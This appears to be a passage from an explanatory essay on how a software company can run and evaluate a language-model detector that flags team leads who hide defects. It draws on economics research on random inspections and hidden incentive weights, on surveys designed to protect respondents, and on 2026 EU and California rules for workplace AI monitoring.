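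In their model, a worker has two tasks. The employer wants both done and can measure both with some error. At the software company, these could be logging defects and briefing the support team. Some leads find logging easier and others find briefing easier, and only the lead knows which. For a lead who finds logging easier, a unit of effort on briefing is λ times as burdensome as a unit on logging, where λ is greater than 1.

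If the company openly rewards both tasks at the same rate, this lead will write only tickets, because briefings are harder. The company could fix this by paying λ times as much for briefings, but it doesn't know which leads need that contract. If it lets leads choose, a lead who prefers tickets will pick the contract meant for the other kind of lead, because it pays more for tickets, and then write only tickets. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of open contracts with pay proportional to results can get both kinds of lead to do both tasks.

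Now suppose the company announces that it will reward only one of the tasks, and that a coin toss will decide which. The lead learns the result after doing the work. (The model also allows a smaller reward, or even a deduction, for the other task.) A lead who has only written tickets earns nothing extra if the coin favours briefings. People who dislike risk value extra pay most when they would otherwise have little, so the lead does some briefings as insurance. Under the model's assumptions, the remaining imbalance is

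effort on tickets − effort on briefings = ln λ / (rβ)

where r is how strongly the lead dislikes risk and β is the reward per unit of the chosen task. Suppose λ is 1.5, r is 1 and β is 2. The lead puts 0.44 units of effort into tickets and 0.24 into briefings. An open scheme that paid 1 for each task, the same on average, would get 1 unit of tickets and no briefings.

The lead's reward is now either 0.88 or 0.48, depending on the coin. The company has to pay more for the lead to accept that risk, and in this example total effort also falls by about a third. So hiding the weights is worthwhile only if the company badly needs both tasks done. Ederer and colleagues find that some open contract is better if the employer already knows which task each worker prefers, if workers hardly mind risk, or if the employer doesn't much need balance between the tasks. Hiding the weights is better, for example,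 when workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and the measures are accurate.

The leads in this scheme know both tasks and the odds, so it is very different from a vague rule, which Efthymiou and colleagues found can steer people towards whatever they feel confident will count. In the model, both tasks also leave results that the company can measure. It therefore supports random weights for two outcomes such as tickets and briefings, but doesn't help with leads who keep a defect out of every record.

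### When to announce where the checks will be

An employer that can't check everything can also choose whether to announce what it will check. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this to police who have too few cars to watch every road. Suppose the software company makes 100 releases a year, a lead gains 10 by not logging a release's defects, and the penalty for being caught is 50. Assume for now that a check always finds an unlogged defect. If the company can check 30 releases and keeps its choice secret, the expected penalty is 15 per release, so leads log everything. If it can check only 10, the expected penalty is 5, so they hold defects back in every release. The company would then do better to announce which 10 it will check, because leads would at least log the defects in those.

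Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard respond best when the school announces exactly what the test covers, while students who learn more easily learn more under a vaguer standard. Leads also differ, and even 30 secret checks wouldn't be enough to persuade one who would lose 20 by logging.

### Surprise inspections at Chilean fish markets

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, used the 2015 ban to test whether surprise inspections work better than scheduled ones. Fish vendors travel in groups, called circuits, between outdoor markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly chose 83 of 106 circuits for inspections by the national fisheries service. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and had to pay $200, about two weeks' earnings.

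In 39 of these circuits, inspectors kept to a regular schedule. In the other 44, the researchers varied the days. They also randomly varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week. To measure the results, they sent people posing as shoppers on about 900 visits to stalls to try to buy hake.

Unpredictable inspections reduced the chance that a stall would sell hake in any form by 19.2 percentage points compared with uninspected circuits. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6.0 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Weekly inspections reduced the chance of a sale by 16.2 points and twice-weekly inspections by only 7.0. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think more visits gave vendors more chances to learn how inspectors searched. But the gap between weekly and twice-weekly inspections was not statistically significant (p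 = 0.28), so it is a weak reason for a company to check less often.

The shoppers saw some of the tactics vendors had learned. Some vendors kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said fishermen had caught it in August, before the ban, a claim inspectors tended to let pass. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it. Vendors also sold more hake at the markets in their circuit that inspectors weren't visiting. This last finding is less certain because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each circuit.

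Vendors mostly knew about the ban before the trial, and the researchers varied only the inspectors' timetable. Their result therefore supports keeping the timing of checks secret, but not the rule itself. It has little bearing on the detector's own reading, since the detector reads every message every day. It applies better to checks by people, such as reviewing a release to find out whether a lead held anything back, although what a lead remembers is much harder to check than what a vendor has on a stall.

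Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's theoretical model, like Lazear's, implies that inspectors who can make only a few visits do better over the long run by concentrating on one market than by spreading their visits across many.

The researchers also tried telling shoppers about the ban, with letters, flyers and posters. This reduced hake sales by around 13 points, about as much as inspections did on average, though neither estimate is precise. Vendors in areas with only the campaign did not hide or freeze their fish. The government later expanded the campaign. The software company could similarly explain the five-day rule to engineers and support staff, who can ask a lead where the ticket is.

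### What goes wrong when staff don't know the rules

Some leads hold defects back because nobody has told them that a mention in chat doesn't count as logging. If 20 of the 60 defects held back each month come from such leads, a one-page explanation could prevent a third of them without any reports. If the company kept the rule secret, it would be disciplining people for something they would have stopped doing if asked.

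Keeping the rules secret can also discourage people with nothing to hide from speaking. In *The Invisible Cage*, Hatim Rahman (2021) studied freelancers on an online labour platform for more than three years through interviews, archival data and first-hand use of the platform. To tell freelancers apart more clearly, the platform had started scoring them with an algorithm whose criteria it kept secret. Freelancers knew the score affected their chances of getting work but couldn't work out how to raise it. Some experimented while others cut back their activity on the platform, depending partly on how much they needed it for work and whether their score had already dropped.

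Freelancers with a public score are in a different position from employees with a manager, and interviews can't establish how common each reaction is. But a lead who is unsure what gets reported can react in the same way, by saying less in chat about everything. The company couldn't tell this lead from one who was moving awkward conversations elsewhere. Arianna Anaya, the writing teacher who discovered that others were reading her comments to students, told the Associated Press that it had made her "quite paranoid".

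Secret rules also make the detector's mistakes last longer, because a lead who knows only that something went wrong can't correct the record. If the lead knows that the detector looks for unlogged defects, they can point out that "the export thing" was a request for a new file format rather than a defect.

Rules like this don't stay secret for long. The detector in the first example sends 65 reports a month. If each report has a 2% chance of leading somebody to tell a colleague what triggered it, the chance that the rule leaks is 73% in the first month and 98% within three. Well-connected leads will hear first, and new recruits and remote workers may hear last, so for a while the company would mostly catch leads who have few close contacts at work.

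The date of an inspector's next visit is easier to keep secret over time, because the company can pick a new one at random each time. A lead who finds out which release the company checked in March can't use that to predict which one it will check in April.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to tell staff why they are processing their personal data. If software alone makes a decision with serious effects on someone, the employer must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. This duty may still apply if a reviewer approves whatever the detector flags. Employers must also disclose who receives the data, at least by category, but the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about a Finnish bank that this doesn't normally cover a company's own employees. So the GDPR may not require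 the software company to tell leads whether their manager sees the reports.

The EU's AI Act is more specific. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them, and high-risk systems include those that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Garrigues. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Article 26 requires employers to disclose that the system is in use, which is much less than explaining its threshold.

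The US states of New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine require employers to notify workers of monitoring, the Associated Press reports. New York's law, in force since May 2022, covers phone, email and internet use. An employer can comply by telling new staff in writing that it may monitor all of these at any time. A lead would learn almost nothing about the detector from that notice. Connecticut's law exempts an employer from giving notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct and expects monitoring to produce evidence of it.

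California nearly required much more notice. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work, saying its notification requirements were too broad. The version he signed on 30 September 2026 dropped the broad duty to give advance notice, according to National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* (2026).

The new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies from 1 July 2027. It covers systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation to help people make decisions that materially affect someone. An employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone on the basis of such a system alone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with other information or the underlying data, and the employer must give the employee written notice along with the decision. The employee can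 then request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used, in a form that doesn't identify other people. If a dispute reaches court and it emerges that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The first disciplinary case will end some of the secrecy around a value-gap detector. A lead who gets a description of six chat messages about unlogged defects can work out what the company was looking for and tell others. The law requires the company to protect the engineer who wrote the messages, but not to reveal the model's confidence level.

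SB 947 also leaves the California privacy agency's regulations in place. From 1 January 2027, these regulations require larger businesses to give notice before using a system that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as dismissals. A company whose reviewers really make up their own minds would probably fall outside this rule.

Two other California laws limit monitoring but don't require notice. One bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer an employee's emotional state, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and counts systems that collect employees' communications as surveillance tools. Littler Mendelson's *California’s 2026 AI Legislation Wave* (2026) warns that employers may struggle to distinguish a tool that judges whether a call-centre worker was rude from one that infers emotions. An openness score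 that rates a lead as "defensive" could have the same problem, but a check for a missing ticket would not. The other law began as a ban on monitoring in places such as cafeterias and lounges, but legislators narrowed it in the last days of the session. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), covers only bathrooms.

In a survey of 8,000 people, 82% wanted the law to require employers to disclose AI monitoring, and 58% believed their own employer used such monitoring, according to TechRadar's *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI*. Owl Labs, which sells video-conferencing equipment, ran the survey, and the article doesn't make clear whether the figures are for Britain or the whole world. Employees may want to know that monitoring exists without caring about a model's confidence level, so the survey supports only the first item on the company's list.

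### Open rules and unpredictable checks

The software company could explain the rules in full but keep the timing of its follow-up checks unpredictable. After a lead signs off a release, a random draw would determine whether somebody outside the department reviews it, interviews the engineers and compares any defects with the tickets. Because the draw happens after the sign-off, nobody can leak the result before then.

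| Detail | What to tell staff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The detector and what it reads | Everything, before launch | Many employers have a legal duty to give notice, and staff will find out |
| Values and behaviours | Everything, with examples | Leads can't correct conduct they don't know is at issue |
| Five-day limit | The exact limit | A lead can find it by holding back a few defects |
| Model's confidence level | Nothing beyond the fact that one exists | It mainly helps people who want to word their way around it |
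| Recipient and consequences | Everything, including exceptions | Leads who suspect hidden discipline move to the phone |
| Releases that people will check | The odds, but not the choice | A new draw each time keeps the secret fresh |

Telling leads who receives a report matters most when the report is private. In the earlier example, a lead who thought the chance of later discipline was above 2% did better by shifting channels, so a private report loses its main advantage if leads don't know it is private. The company can still keep an individual investigation secret, as long as it has told staff that it sometimes investigates.

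The confidence level will be the hardest thing to justify keeping secret, because staff have to trust that the company set it fairly. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that many employers with surveillance tools involve employee boards in reviewing them. The software company could let an elected group of staff see the confidence level and the error rates if they agree to keep the level secret.

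This arrangement has to deter a lead who has read every rule. In the first worked table, the lead lost 10 by logging a defect and 6 by discussing it off the record. The 6 was 2 in effort plus an expected penalty of 4 (a 0.1 chance of a report × a 0.8 chance of action × a penalty of 50). Suppose the company also checks one release in five, and a check has a 70% chance of finding a defect that the lead held back. The chance of getting caught rises to about 0.23, and the total loss from discussing the defect off the record rises to 11, which makes logging it slightly better for the lead. If leads knew in advance which releases the company would check, they would log defects in those and go on hiding them in the rest.

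If a check found only 30% of held-back defects, the company would have to check more than a third of its releases. False reports also raise the share it must check. If both the detector and the checks wrongly blamed honest leads 5% of the time, the company would have to check a little over a quarter of releases even if checks found 70% of held-back defects. It could check fewer if it reduced false reports or made logging defects less of a burden.

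An open-minded lead fares much better under these rules than Rahman's freelancers did. The lead knows what to do, by when, and who will hear about a failure, but not whether somebody will spend a day checking the release. That uncertainty may still make some leads anxious, and each check takes up engineers' time. The company could publish the number of checks and their results every quarter, so that leads can see whether it is keeping to the odds it announced.

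A company that can check only one release in twenty shouldn't keep its choice secret, because a lead who shifted would have only about a 0.13 chance of being caught. The lead would lose about 7 by shifting (2 in effort and 5 in expected penalty) but 10 by logging, and so would still have reason to shift. The company would do better to follow Lazear and announce that it will always check the releases in which a hidden defect could do the most harm, such as software for hospitals. Leads would probably still hide some defects in the other releases.

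## Testing whether fewer reports mean better conduct

Suppose that a year after launch, the software company's detector sends 80 reports a month, down from 200. The company can't tell from the count alone why reports fell. Leads may have become more open, or better at gaming the detector. The detector may have become worse at recognising held-back defects, for example because the vendor changed its language model. Or engineers may be too frightened to mention defects at all, in which case the company knows less than it did before the launch.

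A fall in reports from people can even be a bad sign. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by staff at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms whose staff used internal reporting systems more actively faced fewer material lawsuits and paid smaller settlements, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment*. This is only a correlation, and well-run firms may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. But a board shouldn't assume that conduct has improved if staff complaints fall along with the detector's reports.

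### A theft detector in 392 restaurants

Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied American restaurants that installed software called Restaurant Guard. It searched sales records for signs that servers were stealing, such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash, and sent managers a weekly report. The restaurants got the software at different times, depending on where the vendor's installation team was that week, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with restaurants still waiting for it.

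The theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%. Sales of drinks, the main source of theft, rose by about 10.5%, and tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8%. If servers had only switched to tricks the software didn't recognise, identified theft could still have fallen, but revenue should have stayed the same. The researchers can't say how much of the extra revenue came from a drop in theft that the software had never caught, and how much from servers selling harder to replace their lost income. Most of the change came from existing staff, not from replacing dishonest servers.

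This case is unusually close because a real employer's detector reported named staff and the researchers had separate measures of what those staff did. However, sales records need much less interpretation than chat. Servers also earn tips, so they had a reason to put effort into service once stealing became riskier. The software company can copy the method, but it shouldn't expect a similar improvement, because a lead who stops hiding defects gets no such reward.

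### Setting up the test

The company has to measure practice before leads hear about the detector, because they may change how they write once they know about it. Pierce and colleagues could calculate earlier theft from old sales records, and the software company can likewise calculate the share of defects logged before release for several past releases. If the share was 52%, 66%, 57% and 65% in the last four, a rise to 66% after the detector launches is little evidence of better conduct.

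Staff can't improve this share by gaming the detector. The company needs at least one more such measure, because customers may never run into some of the defects that leads hide. It could survey engineers about whether their lead expects them to keep quiet. Like the undercover shoppers in the Chilean fish trial, both measures are independent of what the monitor found.

The detector itself also needs to be checked. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), one version of a Mistral language model replaced another as the judge of a set of proposals. The proposals, prompts and threshold stayed the same, but 59% of the top selections changed, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Judging proposals is a different task from finding held-back defects, but an update to the detector could plausibly change the number of reports just as abruptly.

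The company could detect such a change by rescoring old messages, as with the openness score. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people label before monitoring starts. The software company could set aside 300 old exchanges, including 100 in which a lead held back a defect, and run the detector on them every month. If it caught 80 of the 100 at launch and only 32 a year later, the detector's decline alone could explain a fall from 200 reports to 80, provided false reports fell in proportion. Even if it still catches 80, leads may have learned to write in ways it misses, which this test wouldn't show because the old exchanges contain only the old wording.

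The company should then introduce the detector in some departments before others. With 20 departments, it could draw lots for ten to start in January and ten in July. The estimated effect on logging by the end of June is

effect = (early group after − early group before) − (late group after − late group before)

The second bracket removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone, such as a better testing tool or a quiet half-year. Drawing lots stops the company from starting with its most cooperative department heads, whose teams might have improved anyway. The comparison can still mislead if leads in the early departments pass awkward defects to teams in the late ones, which would make the late group look worse and the detector look more effective than it is. Leads in the late group may also start preparing before July, which would make the detector look less effective.

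The company can test changing who receives reports in the same way, by sending them to the lead in some departments and to the manager in others. But with only 20 departments, it should test one change at a time. If it introduced the detector and three kinds of routing at once, each group would have about five departments, and one unusual release could determine the result.

Finally, nobody's pay or discipline should depend on the independent measures. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion to judge managers on their teams' logging to prevent collusion. A company that does so needs another measure for the test, such as the survey, because managers will start trying to influence the one that affects their bonus. Restaurant revenue did affect servers' tips, but a server couldn't raise it by fooling the software.

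The four explanations predict different results:

| Reason for fewer reports | Old labelled exchanges | Engineers who say their lead expects silence | Defects logged before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better conduct | Detector catches as many as before | Fewer | More |
| Gaming | As many as before | No clear change | No clear change |
| Weaker detector | Catches fewer | No clear change | No clear change |
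| Frightened staff | As many as before | No fall, but fewer people may answer | No change, or fewer |

### Asking staff without exposing them

An engineer who reports a problem in a survey takes a risk, because the answer could leak or the team lead could guess who gave it. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to reduce this risk at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. A university institute phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

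The researchers randomly chose about half of the workers to answer directly. For the rest, they used "hard garbling", in which the system recorded every yes as a yes and also recorded a yes for about a fifth of the people who said no. Interviewers explained this beforehand and told workers that at least one in every five responses would be recorded as a yes.

Among workers who answered directly, without any of the study's other protections, 1.5% reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. After the researchers corrected for the automatic answers, hard garbling raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%. All three increases were between 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points.

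The researchers also tried chatting with workers first to build trust, and leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither change alone clearly increased reporting. When they combined these two changes with hard garbling, reports of threats rose by more than the separate effects would suggest.

Workers may have responded to the reassuring script rather than to the garbling, since interviewers also told them that the system made it safe to report an issue. Boudreau and colleagues asked two questions to check that workers understood the method. When they counted anyone who got either question wrong as having said no, the increases shrank only slightly, to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. They also asked all workers a fourth sensitive question directly. Those who had just heard the script were no more likely to say yes, which suggests that it didn't make people more forthcoming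 in general. The researchers still can't rule out that the script had an effect, and they propose a trial with the same script in which only one answer in 100 is automatic.

The increase would probably be smaller at the software company, where fewer people may be hiding the truth from a survey. Harassment is a much more painful subject than a late ticket, and garment workers have less protection than software engineers. The company has to use the same method before and after launch. If it asked directly the first time and used hard garbling the second, recorded complaints could rise nearly fourfold without any change in conduct.

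### Why automatic complaints protect people

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a principal, an agent and a monitor who knows what the agent does. Tirole's model has the same three roles, but there the agent offers favours, while here the agent threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after a complaint, every intervention proves that the monitor complained. The agent can then make retaliation depend on whether the monitor complained, so the monitor keeps quiet. To keep receiving complaints, the principal must sometimes intervene without one and must not act on every complaint.

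Suppose 12% of engineers would say yes and the system turns 20% of the noes into yeses. It then records a yes for 29.6% of engineers, of whom only about two in five said yes. A lead who sees a leaked yes therefore can't be sure that the engineer complained. Keeping quiet is also no longer perfectly safe, because the system may record a yes anyway. If the lead retaliates in proportion to their suspicion, these effects together reduce the extra risk of saying yes by about two thirds.

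According to Boudreau and colleagues, the theory also suggests introducing consequences in stages. The principal should start with very mild enforcement and add noise until people are willing to complain, then make enforcement stricter while keeping the amount of noise the same. Their own study covers only the first stage, so nobody yet knows whether the clothing workers would have kept talking if complaints had led to serious action. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) says that a recorded yes could justify sending a manager to a training seminar or reviewing their year more thoroughly, but that dismissal would need further investigation.

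An older method, randomised response, has the person answering add the noise. For example, an engineer privately rolls a die, says yes on a one or a two, and otherwise tells the truth. But an engineer who rolls a one and fears the lead can just say no. If everyone does this, a yes becomes incriminating again. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* that such methods can even produce lower estimates than direct questions, because people worry that others will take an innocent answer as an admission.

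*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024) reports that randomised response worked better in the laboratory than theory predicted, though hard garbling still beat direct questions. In the same experiments, false accusations slightly but persistently biased the estimates. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that their workers made no false accusations. To check, they looked at workers with enough schooling to become supervisors, who might gain from accusing their own supervisors, and found no consistent sign that these workers drove the results. A software engineer who wants the lead's job may be less honest, which is another reason to keep the answers out of promotion decisions.

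### From recorded answers to an estimate

If p is the share of engineers who really say yes, g the automatic share and r the share the system records as yes, then r = p + (1 − p)g. Solving for p yields the estimator

p = (r − g) / (1 − g)

If g = 0.20 and r = 0.30, then p = 0.125. Out of 1,000 engineers, 125 say yes and 875 say no. The system changes 175 of the noes to yes, which brings the total to 300 yeses.

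The noise makes the estimate less precise. If 1,000 engineers answer directly and 12% say yes, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If the system gives each no an independent 20% chance of being changed to yes, the margin is about 3.5 points. Boudreau and colleagues narrowed the margin by deciding in advance which two of every ten records would be recorded as yes, whatever the person answered. With 1,000 engineers, this leaves 800 unaltered answers and a margin of about 2.3 points, the same as for a direct survey of 800 people.

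Fixing the number in advance weakens the protection, though. If a lead knows that the system marks exactly two of a team's ten records and sees three, they can tell that somebody complained. The software company could instead fix the number across all 1,000 engineers rather than within each team, which would keep the overall estimate precise without creating this problem.

### Reading a fall from 200 reports to 80

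Suppose 1,000 engineers answer the survey before the launch and again a year later, with the number of automatic answers fixed in advance, and the company samples 400 defects each time. The margin of error is about 3 points for a change in the survey estimate and 6 to 7 points for a change in logging. A fall from 200 reports to 80 is much too large to be due to chance.

In the first case, the survey estimate moves from 12% to 11%, and the share of defects logged before release from 60% to 61%. Practice has probably changed little. If leads were holding back 60% fewer defects, the survey estimate should have dropped to around 5%, well outside the margin of error. The company should next rerun the detector on the old labelled exchanges. If it catches far fewer of them than before, it has become weaker. If it catches as many, gaming and fear remain as possible explanations, and the company can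 look for signs of each form of gaming, such as less use of chat in release week. If fear is the cause, engineers would write less about defects even on teams whose leads log everything, and fewer of them might answer the survey.

In the second case, the survey estimate falls to 6% and logging rises to 80%. Both changes are well outside their margins, so leads have very likely become more open. The recorded rate falls only from 29.6% to 24.8%, so a manager looking at the raw answers would miss that the estimate had halved. These changes alone don't show that the detector caused the improvement. Suppose the figures come from the early departments, and logging in the late departments also rose from 60% to 75% before they had the detector. The detector's estimated effect on logging is then only 5 percentage points. With 400 defects from each group in each period, the margin is about 9 points,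 so the detector may have had no effect.

Even that margin is optimistic, because it is calculated as if each defect were independent evidence. One badly chosen release date can affect all the defects in a department. It would be safer to calculate one change per department and compare the ten early changes with the ten late ones.

Suppose logging rises to 72% but the survey estimate moves only to 11%. The rise in logging is too large to be chance, so something has improved, but there are at least three possible explanations. Leads may be logging the defects that customers would soon find and hiding the rest. A new testing tool may be opening tickets automatically, in which case logging should have risen in the late departments too. Or leads may be more open, while engineers have become more willing to say yes on the survey because nobody suffered after the first one. To check the last explanation,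 the company could ask engineers about something the detector doesn't cover, such as whether leads hide slipping delivery dates. If engineers report more of that too, they may have become more candid.

The company should run the test for another release and have a support engineer check whether the extra tickets describe real faults. The current evidence doesn't justify announcing a success or switching the detector off.

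### What the tests cannot settle

These tests are too imprecise for judging individual leads. On a team of seven engineers, each with a separate 20% chance of an automatic yes, the margin of error is more than 40 percentage points. If the system records no yeses, the formula even gives an estimate of −25%. Boudreau and colleagues avoided this problem by combining data from 112 teams. They estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but that only 8% of those teams had a second such worker. A rule requiring two complaints before an investigation would therefore miss most such cases. The software company could learn something similar about its leads in general, but not which ones to investigate.

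A fault in year-end accounting may also stay hidden long after the three months are up, and a dangerous fault may be so rare that no survey or sample includes one. Early results can understate a real change, as in the restaurants, where the weekly reduction in theft grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third.

An independent measure can become a target even if the company never attaches a bonus to it. Once leads know that the board looks at the survey, some will tell their engineers to answer no. Hard garbling helps because a lead who sees a yes can't tell whether the engineer disobeyed. Logging is easier to game, since leads can agree to classify a defect reported by a customer as a feature request, which keeps it out of the sample. Somebody outside the departments should choose the sample and classify the defects.

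Each new measure also adds to what the company knows about its staff. To work out how many teams have a problem, the survey must record each engineer's team, which makes a leak more dangerous. If the board only needs the overall rate, the survey shouldn't record teams. The company should also hire an outside organisation to run the survey and store only the garbled answers. Engineers can't check whether the system garbles their answers, so they have to trust whoever operates it. In Bangladesh, researchers had to discard 101 interviews because one interviewer hadn't followed the procedure for entering answers.

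### When to change the detector or switch it off

Before launch, when nobody's reputation depends on the system yet, the company should write down its grounds for changing or ending it. It also needs to decide how large an improvement would justify the monitoring. A rise of 10 points in logging over two releases might be a reasonable minimum.

The company should change who receives the reports if the results differ by recipient. Suppose that where compliance gets the reports, employees log no more defects than before and stop discussing them in chat, while logging improves where only the lead sees the reports. The company should then send more reports only to leads and reserve compliance for the serious ones. If private reports achieve nothing in two releases, leads may be unable or unwilling to change things, and the company could try sending the reports to managers who can move a release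 date.

The company should narrow the detector if one part of it brings the benefit and another causes the harm. For example, the check for unlogged defects may work, while team leads respond to the openness score only by learning new phrases. Or engineers may say in the survey that they now hesitate to write about any problems. The company could then stop monitoring everyday chat but continue to monitor tickets and the recorded sign-off meeting.

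If neither independent measure improves and the margins of error rule out the minimum improvement, the detector isn't changing practice. It may still be worth keeping as an alarm if reviewers regularly use it to find serious defects they would otherwise miss. If they don't, the company should switch it off. The company should act sooner if logging falls in the early departments compared with the late ones, if leads punish engineers whose messages led to reports, or if anyone uses private reports for discipline after the company promised not to.

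If the evidence remains unclear, the company could switch the detector off in a random half of its departments for two releases and keep measuring. If leads in those departments still log as many defects as leads in the other half, the company probably doesn't need the detector.
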